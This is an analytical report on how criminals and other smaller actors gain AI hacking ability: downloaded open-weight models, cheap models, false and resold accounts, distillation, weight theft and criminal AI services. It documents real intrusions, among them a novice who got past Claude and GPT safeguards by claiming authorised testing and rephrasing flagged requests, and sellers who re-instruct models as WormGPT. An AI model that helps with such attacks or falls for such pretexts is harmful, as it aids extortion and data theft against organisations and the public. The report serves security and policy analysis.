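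Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that actors can use only the AI models they train themselves, an assumption they later drop. This matters a great deal for hacking, because a gang with $10,000 only has to wait until a single developer can afford to train a capable model and is willing to publish it. That happens years before the cost of training one falls to $10,000.

Leading developers can still stay ahead, partly by spending more. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023. But a lead matters less where extra performance makes no practical difference, which Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. Attacking a small firm with an unpatched server is probably such a case, because a cheap model may be enough to break in.

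### Published weights

Downloading a published model gives a smaller actor a copy that the developer can't monitor or withdraw. The developer's safeguards are often weak even before anyone removes them. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks.

Hardware is the main thing the user still lacks. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a model in the three-trillion-parameter class, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the file would be about 1.5 terabytes. A top consumer graphics card holds around 32 gigabytes, so it would take nearly fifty of them just to hold the model in memory.

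Few people will buy fifty graphics cards, but anyone can rent larger machines or pay a hosting company that already runs the model and charges by the token. Using a hosting company is by far the easier option, but it gives up some of the privacy that made downloading the model attractive, because the company can read the requests. An attacker must therefore choose between low cost and privacy, at least with the largest models.

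Open-weight models have also lacked some of the skills of the best closed ones. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 kept track of a long attack and recovered from setbacks better than earlier open-weight models. But it had no verified successes on the harder FrontierCyber set, where it did relevant research into vulnerabilities but didn't turn that research into a working attack.

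This route takes about as long as the capability lag, recently four to seven months, plus the time it takes to set the model up. The evidence that it supplies real ability is better than for any other route, because governments and companies can test the same model a criminal would download, although they cannot count how many criminals have downloaded it.

### Last year's ability at a lower price

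A user who doesn't need the best model can often buy last year's level of ability from a smaller or cheaper one. CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) describes research by XBOW, a company that sells AI-run security testing. By August 2026, models one or two tiers below the frontier, including GLM-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.5, were performing strongly on many hacking tasks. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, thought the important change was that these models had become good enough to be worth using, whether or not they were catching up with the frontier. Six months earlier, a cheap model given a long task would "just get lost".

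XBOW has a commercial interest in showing that automated hacking works, but AISI's prices point the same way. Its July 2026 study, which matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 and V4-Pro with Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks, also compared what they cost:

| What the money buys | Closed-weight model | Open-weight model | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on a range | Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 | 1.8 |
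| One 100-million-token run on a range | Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | 71 |
| One task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
| One task that both models always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | 45 |

The first two rows compare the models at equal numbers of tokens, but V4-Pro got less far than Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones for its $1.19. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because they cover tasks that both models solve every time, although these are presumably the easier ones. V4-Pro solved them for about 1/45 of the price. Its tokens were 71 times cheaper, so it seems to have used more of them, perhaps 1.6 times as many.

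AISI used the prices that the models' own developers advertised. It ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real bills could differ.

An attacker can make up for a cheap model's lower success rate by running it many times. If a model succeeds in a fraction *q* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is *1 − (1 − q)^n*. A model that succeeds once in twenty tries has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 45, and at V4-Pro's prices those 45 tries cost the same as one try with Opus 4.5. Repetition doesn't help when *q* is zero, as it was for long attacks by most cheap models until recently. It also works less well on a real network, where the first dozen failures may alert somebody, but an attacker who doesn't care which company he robs can avoid this problem by trying each one once.

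Scale can help strong models too. CyberScoop describes an Anthropic experiment with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 on 15 open-source projects, in which agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities using 6.5 million tokens, and a coordinated group found 266 using 27 million. At the price AISI paid for Opus, 27 million tokens would cost about $23, and an ordinary criminal could afford the search even at ten times that price. The figures therefore don't really support CyberScoop's suggestion that few people or organisations could afford such research. Getting access to Mythos Preview was probably harder than paying for the tokens.

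Martin reports that in December AISI put the cost of each successful Kimi K3.1 Pro attack at about $42. This was the price of using the model through a hosted service, and each attempt could use up to 200 million tokens (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*).

The $42 figure excludes failed runs. Kimi succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts on Doing Life, so if failed runs cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about $140. On the harder version, where it succeeded once in ten attempts, each success would have cost $420. The true figures may be higher, because a run that never finishes can use up its whole allowance.

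The price per run also leaves out most of the other requirements of an attack. On Doing Life, the model started inside the network, so a real attacker would first have to find or buy a way in. On the harder version it started outside, but AISI had deliberately exposed a website with a known weakness. AISI's expert staff had also set up the tools and chosen the target. Anyone running the model privately would need the hardware too, and a criminal would still have to turn access into money without getting caught. The price per run is therefore a much better guide to what an experienced group would pay to attack its next hundred victims than to what a beginner would pay to start.

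### Accounts opened under false pretences

The quickest route is to sign up for a publicly released closed model. Anyone who can pass as a legitimate customer can use it on the day it comes out, without renting hardware. But the developer's safeguards apply, and the police may obtain its records.

Filtering is difficult because honest security work looks much like crime. A hospital technician and a criminal may ask exactly the same question about the hospital's server, and the model can't check who owns it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in a hacking campaign after posing as a security firm doing defensive tests. That group was not a smaller actor, but a small criminal could tell the same lie just as easily.

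The best evidence of how widely false accounts are used comes from a dispute about copying models rather than hacking. In September 2026, three US agencies accused Chinese developers of creating fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agencies also said the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams. If the agencies are right, people using false or shared accounts got millions of answers from closed services over more than a year.

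That would show that checks on who opens an account were weak. It would be weaker evidence about the filters on hacking, because someone copying a model mostly wants ordinary answers about programming and reasoning, which the filters allow. Developers have since tried checking customers' identities, which has affected honest researchers as well as attackers.

### Resold and leaked access

A person who can't open an account, or doesn't want to be traced, can buy access from someone who has one. The US agencies described a grey market of middlemen, known as transfer stations, who pass customers' requests to American models and hide the requests' origin, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. When a model's developer closed one path, the operators switched to another automatically.

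In February 2025, Microsoft named members of a network it called Storm-2139 and accused them of using customers' stolen login details to get into its AI services and reselling the access. The buyers mostly made abusive images, including fake sexual images of celebrities. The case had little to do with hacking, but it shows that a small group without its own AI could run a business on somebody else's closed models.

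Leaked access to a restricted model would be worth much more. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies in April 2026, the public had nothing like it, so a stolen login would have put an outsider months ahead of everyone else. The outsider might also have faced looser filters, since the selected companies needed the model for security work.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who have access, so a restricted programme can leak even when almost everybody in it is careful. Suppose a programme has 5,000 users, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of selling or losing a login (both numbers are invented). The chance that at least one does so within the year is *1 − 0.9999^5000*, or about 39%.

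A leaked login does much less lasting damage than a leaked model because the developer can cancel the login. The developer can also watch for accounts whose behaviour changes suddenly, tie each login to particular devices, and give each partner company only as many logins as it needs. How long a leak lasts depends on how soon somebody notices it. Public evidence of resale is good for ordinary accounts but thin for restricted hacking models, partly because those models are new and partly because neither the buyer nor the developer has much reason to publicise a leak.

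### Distillation

A developer distils a stronger model by sending it many questions and training a weaker model to give similar answers. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and the practice is contentious mainly when one company copies another's model in breach of its terms of use.

Smaller actors rarely run such campaigns themselves, but they benefit when a company that has distilled a closed model publishes the result. Distillation strengthens what Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, because the company that follows gets some of the leader's expensive work for the price of a subscription.

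As early as 2024, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. The White House took up the issue in April 2026. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2.

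The accusations, as listed by The Next Web, are that DeepSeek has run campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, that Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT starting in mid-2025, and that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of data obtained this way. CyberScoop quotes them calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Of the Chinese government, they said only that it was probably aware of the campaigns.

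China rejected all of this the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*, reports the commerce ministry's view that the claims were groundless and that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li also complain that the agencies published no evidence. The agencies do accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique.

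So the two governments agree that distillation is common, but disagree about whether these companies broke the rules and how much distillation helped them. The American allegations of rule-breaking are detailed and fit what several companies have reported independently, though outsiders can't check them. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), also found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. It is much harder to establish whether distillation is the core of Chinese development, because nobody outside the companies knows how good GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 would have been without it.

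Distillation may not pass on dangerous hacking skills when the stronger model refuses to demonstrate them. The Decoder's explanation of Kimi K3's weak exploit-building assumes this, and the model's failures on Irregular's harder tests are consistent with it. If this is right, the filters on closed models limit misuse of those models and also weaken the copies distilled from them.

Moonshot said that it had removed hacking-related data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping the model's general coding skills. Even so, it matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. If Moonshot did what it said, a model can get a long way into a company network on general skill alone, by planning, reading error messages and trying again. AISI didn't test exploit development in that comparison, so filtered answers may still pass on little skill at building exploits. A cleaner test would be to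 train two copies of one model, one on a closed model's filtered answers and the other on its unfiltered answers, and give both the same flaws to exploit.

The American agencies recommended that developers get better at detecting distillation and share what they learn. They also suggested quietly giving suspected distillers slightly altered answers. That might spoil a copy without revealing to the copier what went wrong, but as The Next Web points out, a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers and be unable to tell. In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House adviser Michael Kratsios argues that distilled models may not stay competitive as detection improves. That may be true of future models, but better detection does not affect those already available for download.

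### Stolen and leaked weights

Smaller actors could gain the most from theft. A thief who copied the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra would have frontier abilities right away, with no filter on requests, and OpenAI could not take the weights back.

The thief would still need data-centre hardware and people who could run an unfamiliar model without its developer's software, so it would probably be a government or a large company. Pilz and colleagues similarly name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as the likely thieves. A smaller actor would probably get the model only later, if the first thief sold it, published it or lost it, much as others got the NSA's exploits when the Shadow Brokers released them. A state would have good reason to keep a stolen frontier model to itself.

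Little is publicly known about attempts to steal model weights. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, but those secrets concerned the chips and software in Google's data centres, not weights. The clearest case of leaked weights began in February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it. About a week later, somebody posted the files on the internet forum 4chan, without needing to break into Meta. LLaMA was no use for serious hacking, but the leak suggests that any plan to share weights with a large group of trusted people carries a similar risk.

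The standard reference on preventing the theft of model weights is still *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. It describes 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building, and defines five levels of security. The first level should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal syndicates, and the fifth should stop the most capable states when they make a theft a top priority. The researchers thought no developer could yet achieve the fifth level.

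Their main advice was to keep every copy of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give very few people access to them, prepare for disloyal employees, and pay outsiders to attack the defences. They also recommended confidential computing, in which the weights stay encrypted even while the chips are using them.

Developers have put some of this into practice. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than a hundred security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers other than states. Two people must approve access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. At one megabyte per second, for example, a 1.5-terabyte model would take more than 17 days to copy, which gives the security team a reasonable chance of noticing.

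This kind of protection should keep out most smaller actors, who were never the most likely thieves. It is less clear whether it would keep out the states they might later get a copy from. A developer that discovered such a theft might not announce it, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none has happened.

### Criminal services

Most criminals would rather pay a monthly fee for a ready-made service than choose a model, rent hardware and get around safety filters themselves, just as many ransomware gangs already rent their malware. Such a service is convenient for beginners and sometimes offers templates and advice from other customers, but it can't give them more ability than the underlying model has. The seller may also be a fraud or a police informant.

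Several of these products are ordinary models with a new name. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks reported that two services sold as WormGPT ran on Grok, xAI's closed model, and Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The sellers had changed the models' instructions but had not built their own model.

A service like this can improve as soon as its owner switches to a better model, perhaps within days of a new open-weight release. That makes it one of the quickest ways for an ability to reach people who can't handle a model themselves. A seller who depends on a closed model can lose the whole business when the developer bans the account, so better open-weight models make these services harder to shut down as well as more capable.

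There is solid evidence that criminals can buy AI hacking services, but poor evidence of what those services can do. Most of the evidence about their abilities comes from advertisements by sellers who are themselves fraudsters, and from security companies that sell protection against the services. Both have a reason to exaggerate. AISI can give Kimi K3.1 Pro ten attempts at a test network and count the successes, but nobody has published a comparable test of the services criminals buy.

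## What have smaller actors done with these models so far?

Several attackers left their working files on servers where researchers found them, and these files show in some detail how criminals use AI. Other evidence comes from AI developers' reports on their own customers and from investigations at the victims. Few cases are documented, but in some of them one person broke into a dozen or more organisations. When investigators could identify the model, it was usually a closed one.

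### Lone hackers with closed models

In mid-2025 one person used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from 17 organisations, including medical records and bank details, and extort them. SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026) retells the case from a threat report that Anthropic published on 27 August 2025. The attacker had a stolen login and chose the targets. Claude looked for weaknesses, moved through the networks, sorted the stolen files and helped write the ransom notes, some of which demanded more than $500,000. The attacker used Anthropic's own service for about three months and had done serious harm before the company stopped the operation.

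A few weeks later, Anthropic detected the Chinese state-sponsored campaign in which the attackers posed as a security firm. The attackers used Claude Code both to advise on the attacks and to carry them out. They targeted about thirty large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. The lone criminal therefore probably had more victims than the state group, though most likely because the state group picked harder targets.

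Between December 2025 and February 2026, another lone hacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* attributes the finding to the research firm Gambit Security, which said the hacker took hundreds of millions of citizens' records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the stolen data must include several records for many of them or a lot of duplicates. GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025 and was well behind the most advanced models by the time of the attacks.

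In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had a zero-day exploit, and judged that AI had helped to make it. If Google is right, this case differs from the others because finding and exploiting unknown flaws used to be the scarcest hacking skill. The criminals may not have harmed anyone with the exploit, though.

The most detailed record of a novice at work came out in June 2026. OALABS, a security research group, received a copy of a hacker's working directory from a hijacked server he was using to launch attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that he had used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. He had also edited his CV on the server, which revealed his full name and that he was a young man living in Addis Ababa.

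The directory held more than 1,000 sessions with the two developers' programming agents. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes how the man often gave only vague instructions and Claude did the rest, from researching each company's systems to writing exploits and collecting data. He told the models that he was doing authorised security work. Opus 4.5 flagged nine violations of its usage policy and GPT-5.2 flagged one, so fewer than 1% of sessions triggered the safeguards. After each flag, he rephrased the request and got what he wanted.

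### Criminal campaigns in the second half of 2026

In July 2026 researchers described JADEPUFFER, which they called the first documented case of "agentic ransomware". A language model ran the whole attack, against cloud servers, according to *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'* (Cawley, 2026). It also lost the data it had encrypted. That is bad for the criminal as well as the victim, because people will stop paying ransoms if they hear that paying doesn't get their files back.

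At the end of that month, *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used DeepSeek's models to run attacks on organisations in Asia. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups also used AI, and that they more than doubled their attacks after they began using it for routine tasks and malware development.

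In September, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) described a profit-seeking attacker with a team of cooperating agents. Few human crews could have collected thousands of logins in that time, but not every stolen login leads to a robbed company, because somebody still has to use or sell it.

The same month, a criminal broke into a group of British schools and used its network to reach other schools. He was an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware gang, which means he used the gang's software in his attacks. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, a November 2026 investigation by the security company Bitdefender, Baciu infers from the attacker's behaviour that he used AI. When a command failed, the next version arrived 40 to 101 seconds later. A complete rewrite took no longer than a small correction, which would be odd for someone typing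 by hand. The attacker took minutes to move on to a new task. Baciu thinks a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries. Apart from the program that encrypted the files, the attacker used ordinary Windows tools and a few public ones, none of them new.

CrowdStrike, another security company, published a report on 21 October about four attackers whose agents made decisions and executed commands. Two attackers used sophisticated software to connect the model to its tools, and two used simple software. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that those with simple software still got into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the main limit on running such campaigns at scale was the budget for tokens, not engineering difficulty, and warned that low-skilled hackers were likely to become much more dangerous within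 a year. CrowdStrike sells protection against such hackers, but its conclusion about cost is consistent with AISI's figure of about $42 for each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on a test network.

In November the security company CloudSEK reported on an affiliate of another ransomware gang, Rhysida, who had left his server open to the internet. The server held ransomware, notes in fluent Russian, and data from organisations in the United States, Europe, India, Brazil and Indonesia. The affiliate used OpenCode, an open-source agent, for reconnaissance and building tools, and had it keep notes so that a new session could continue where the last one stopped. He set the targets himself, and the agent needed his permission before trying stolen passwords. CloudSEK thinks he was probably behind a breach at a Brazilian state court, which confirmed a leak of files.

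IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) emphasises how often the affiliate failed. He scanned hundreds of thousands of British internet addresses for one flaw without a confirmed success, and built an exploit for another flaw but never found a target for it. Every confirmed break-in came from a leaked login, a default password or a missing patch.

The largest theft of the autumn was probably the work of a state. The Record reported in November 2026 that hackers had taken about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, and that the FBI blamed North Korea. North Korean hackers were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before these models existed. According to Binance's investigation, the attackers prepared for months, partly through sham job interviews, and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal, quoted in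 The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), argued that the tool belonged to Binance and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft shows the danger of giving an AI tool access to valuable systems, but very little about what AI adds to an attacker's skills.

### "Black October"

A week before the Binance theft, several serious flaws in widely used software became public almost at once, and commentators began to speak of "Black October". *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight separate problems, including two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, and two in GitLab, which companies use to store and manage code. Some Linux vulnerabilities leaked because somebody posted them in the wrong group chat.

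The two PHP flaws, which the press called PHP2Shell, alarmed people most. Two professional security teams found them: Calif, a Californian company working in an OpenAI programme to repair open-source software, and Wiz, which belongs to Google. They used two closed frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, to find the flaws and build exploits that proved the danger. A 2024 audit had already found one of the flaws, but PHP's developers left it unfixed because they had more pressing problems, they couldn't agree on a fix, and nobody could work out how to exploit it. The models found a way to do so, which matches Epoch AI's conclusion that Mythos Preview's large advance was in building exploits.

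News of the flaws then leaked before the patch was ready, and PHP's developers released it a day early, on 21 October. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for leaking a video of the exploit and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours early. Silcock reports disruption at thousands of sites, including much of the British government and the Japanese banking system, as owners shut down their servers. Many of them were disrupted by this precaution rather than by an attack, like the NHS trusts that turned off their email during WannaCry.

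Amazon's researchers traced the first attempts to use the flaws to 17 October, four days before the patch, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began soon after the patch's release. But *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026) cites dozens of experts who said that none of the attempts had succeeded by 23 October. Most of the published exploits worked only under ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos announced a successful attack and then withdrew the claim. John Hultquist of Google said that his team had confirmed no successful attacks but that limited ones might have begun.

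CrowdStrike's analysis, also dated 23 October, explains why success was rare. Most of the exploits it examined only crashed the program, and an attacker would have to adapt them to each server's version and settings, according to Security NEXT's *「PHP2Shell」汎用的なRCEは当面困難との分析* (2026). The American authorities later warned that attackers had exploited the flaws, according to Security NEXT. Mass attacks had still not appeared after that, judging by the headline of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

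Several of the failed attempts came from operators of botnets, networks of hijacked devices that criminals use to flood websites with traffic. Botnet operators have always tried each new flaw against everything they can reach, so their interest in PHP2Shell doesn't suggest that they used AI.

There is less evidence about GitLab. Someone tried to break into the Alpine Linux project's code server, and the project rebuilt the server. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) explains that the Alpine team had installed the GitLab update, but that alone hadn't fixed a flaw in Ruby, the programming language GitLab runs on.

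Black October is good evidence of what professional researchers can do with closed models, but we can infer little from it about what criminals can do with any model. Black October matters to smaller actors mainly because models may help them turn each disclosure into an exploit faster.

### What did the AI add?

How much AI helped an attacker depends on what the same person would have done without it, which nobody can observe. The effect probably varies a lot from case to case.

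The man in Addis Ababa is the best evidence that a model can make a novice dangerous. OALABS had the instructions he gave the model, and they were too vague to have produced the results on their own. Without a model, he might still have bought ready-made tools and robbed a few badly defended companies, as beginners did before 2025, but robbing 14 that way would have been a lot.

However, OALABS found him because he was careless. Careless people are probably less skilled than average, and experts who clean up after themselves do not appear in reports, so cases discovered this way may make the typical AI-using hacker look more like a beginner than he is.

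The Rhysida affiliate was an experienced criminal who built his own tools for controlling hacked machines. He got in through the kinds of weaknesses that ransomware crews have exploited for years. IntelFusions concludes that the AI agent made it easier to keep trying all of them at once, and the files support this. AI apparently let him make more attempts per day without giving him any visible new ability.

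We can roughly estimate how much time the model saved in the attack on the schools. Baciu timed nine retries, none of which took longer than 101 seconds, so together they took about 15 minutes at most. If a person had needed five minutes for each (an invented figure), the retries would have taken 45 minutes, so the model would have saved about half an hour. That is trivial for one victim, but it adds up to weeks of work for a gang that attacks several hundred a year. The estimate also assumes that the attacker could have fixed the commands himself. If he couldn't, the attack might have failed without the model.

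Statistics covering many attacks don't solve the problem. CrowdStrike (2026) counted 89% more attacks by groups that use AI in 2025 than in 2024, but such a rise can occur simply because more groups start using AI. If 10 groups used AI in the first year and 19 in the second, and every group made ten attacks a year, attacks by AI-using groups would rise by 90%, from 100 to 190, with no increase in total attacks. CrowdStrike adds that most of the groups that took up AI increased their number of attacks, which is more informative because it follows the same groups over time. But groups that were already growing may have been the quickest to take up new tools. A comparison with similar groups that did not use AI would help to separate the effect of AI from growth that was already under way. Bloomberg's figure for state-affiliated groups has the same weakness.

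The headline figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* is even harder to interpret. A link to AI could mean that a model improved the English in one email, or that it chose and ran every command. Baciu's more useful classification separates attacks in which a model wrote the malware, attacks in which human developers used a model to work faster, and attacks in which a model operated the intrusion. Counting these separately would at least show whether the last kind was becoming common. Even then, a high share of AI use may come to mean little, because AI could become as routine for ransomware crews as email.

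Evaluators could directly measure how much a model helps beginners by giving one group the model and another only a search engine, then asking both to break into the same test network. This wouldn't show how much experienced hacking groups gain, because few of them take part in experiments.

### Which attackers do investigators see?

How much investigators learn about a model depends heavily on where they are standing:

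| Case | Who reported it | What they could examine | Model identified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 organisations extorted, 2025 | Anthropic | Its own service | Yes, closed-weight |
| Chinese state campaign, 2025 | Anthropic | Its own service | Yes, closed-weight |
| At least 14 companies, 2026 | OALABS | The attacker's files | Yes, closed-weight |
| British schools, 2026 | Bitdefender | The victims' systems | No |

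A developer sees only what people do with its own models, so Anthropic's reports feature Claude and would do so even if most criminals preferred other models. A developer also chooses which cases to publish, and may hold back an embarrassing one or publicise an alarming one because it makes the model look powerful. The reports are still valuable, since nobody else could have described the 2025 cases in such detail, but counting them is a poor way to learn which models criminals use.

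Records from attackers' own machines avoid some of this bias because they don't depend on what developers decide to reveal. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes logs that the security company Cisco Talos collected from machines belonging to attackers who used programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. But the study covers cloud-based AI, so it too leaves out anyone who ran a downloaded model at home.

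Victims see almost no evidence of the model behind an attack, because the commands that reach their network look the same whether they came from Claude, from Kimi K3.1 Pro on a rented machine, or from a person. Baciu could not tell which model the schools' attacker had used or whether it ran locally. He couldn't even rule out that somebody was copying text between a chatbot and the victim's network.

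Suppose that 100 criminals use closed models and 100 use downloaded ones, and that the chance of a public report naming the model is 20% for the first group and 2% for the second. Readers would see about 20 cases with closed models and two with downloaded ones, and might conclude that criminals prefer closed models by ten to one, even though they use both equally. These percentages are invented, but public reports very likely do understate the share of criminals who use downloaded models.

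### Do criminals use downloaded models?

Smaller actors almost certainly use private copies of open-weight models for hacking, but the public evidence is indirect. One of the two WormGPT services ran on the open-weight Mixtral. The hacker in Poireault's report used DeepSeek's models in July 2026. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and also sells access through its own service, so the hacker may have had a private copy or an account that DeepSeek could have closed.

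None of the autumn cases described above settles it either. The Rhysida affiliate's case comes closest, but the affiliate used OpenCode, a program that users can connect to either a closed model or an open one.

Uren argues that by June 2026 the man in Addis Ababa could have got the same results from Qwen 3.6, a Chinese model he could have run on his own machine. No incident demonstrates this. AISI's comparisons offer some support for the general point, though they cover DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which are larger than Qwen 3.6. They suggest that an open-weight model roughly as good as Opus 4.5, one of the two models the man used, was available by the time OALABS published his files.

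In October, researchers at Epoch AI gave a stronger demonstration by using GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could copy files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. They are professionals who were looking for flaws to study the risk, but criminals can download the same model.

There is also reason to think that cases are scarce partly because few hackers use open models. Closed models were better at hacking, and through 2025 and early 2026 their safeguards often failed to stop people. A hacker whose requests trigger ten warnings in more than 1,000 sessions has little reason to rent expensive hardware and set up a weaker model. Better filters on closed models would push some criminals towards models that nobody can monitor. Published cases might then become rarer even if the number of attacks did not fall.

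### Has the harm lagged, or only its detection?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if the model fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied that the disaster had not happened. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level, that anyone had been able to download it for over a month, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, attacks would have increased, but the world would have been "more or less fine".

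In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), written after Black October, Lambert largely stands by the argument but is "nervous about it", and admits that "fine" may be too mild a word for a period of expensive and turbulent repair. He thinks a Firefox exploit like Epoch AI's is only one step towards harm, because an attacker also has to get people to visit the page and then do something profitable with their files. The experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) argue that established security measures can largely control AI-run attacks. The Rhysida files partly support them, since basic precautions would have prevented every confirmed break-in. But those precautions were just as well known before WannaCry, and many organisations still don't take them.

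One weakness in Lambert's evidence from GLM-5.3 is that attacks can take months to become public. Bitdefender published its report on the schools seven weeks after the attack, and Anthropic disclosed the Chinese campaign about two months after detecting it. OALABS's report came out six months after the release of GPT-5.2. If a criminal had started using GLM-5.3 on the day of its release, the public would probably not have heard about it a month later, and might never have learned which model was involved.

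However, people quickly notice when hospitals close, payments stop or a country's websites go down, even if they don't know whether AI was involved. No wave of such disruptions followed GLM-5.3, so Lambert is right that the worst predictions had not come true by the end of October. The claim that little had changed is much less certain, because a thief who copies a company's files may leave no sign for months, and a company that discovers the theft may not disclose it.

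Ransomware lies somewhere in between, because the victim always finds out and the gangs often publish victims' names to put pressure on them. In November 2026, IntelFusions reported that ransomware had hit a record in the third quarter, with small gangs claiming most of the victims. This could be because AI let small gangs do the work of large ones, or because large gangs had broken up for other reasons. The gangs' claims may also be wrong, since criminals sometimes lie about whom they have robbed.

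## How much time do defenders have before a flaw is used?

Whether a break-in succeeds often depends on when the software's maker published a patch, when somebody first attacked the flaw, and when the victim installed the patch. In Google's figures, the average time from patch to first attack fell from about two months in 2018 to below zero in 2025, meaning that the first attack came before the patch on average. Most of that fall happened before AI models could write a working exploit. Meanwhile, many victims have been getting slower at installing patches.

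### What the interval measures

To get the time to exploit, researchers subtract one date from another:

*time to exploit = date of first known attack − date of patch or disclosure*

If a company publishes a patch on Monday and the first attack comes on Friday, the time to exploit is four days. If the first attack came on the Friday before, the figure is minus three days. A negative figure means attackers used the flaw as a zero-day.

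The average time from patch to first attack can be negative even if most attacks come after the patch. Suppose attackers first use one flaw 60 days before its patch, another 10 days before, and three others 2, 5 and 28 days after. The mean is minus seven days, but the median is plus two days, and a quick defender could have installed the patch before at least two of the five attacks.

The measured time depends on the starting date chosen. The security company VulnCheck counts from the day a flaw's entry appears in CVE, the public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) treats that date as a proxy for when defenders learn of the flaw. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity says the reality is more complex. If the software's maker has already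 published a warning, an attack before the catalogue entry looks like a zero-day, even though attentive defenders knew about the flaw.

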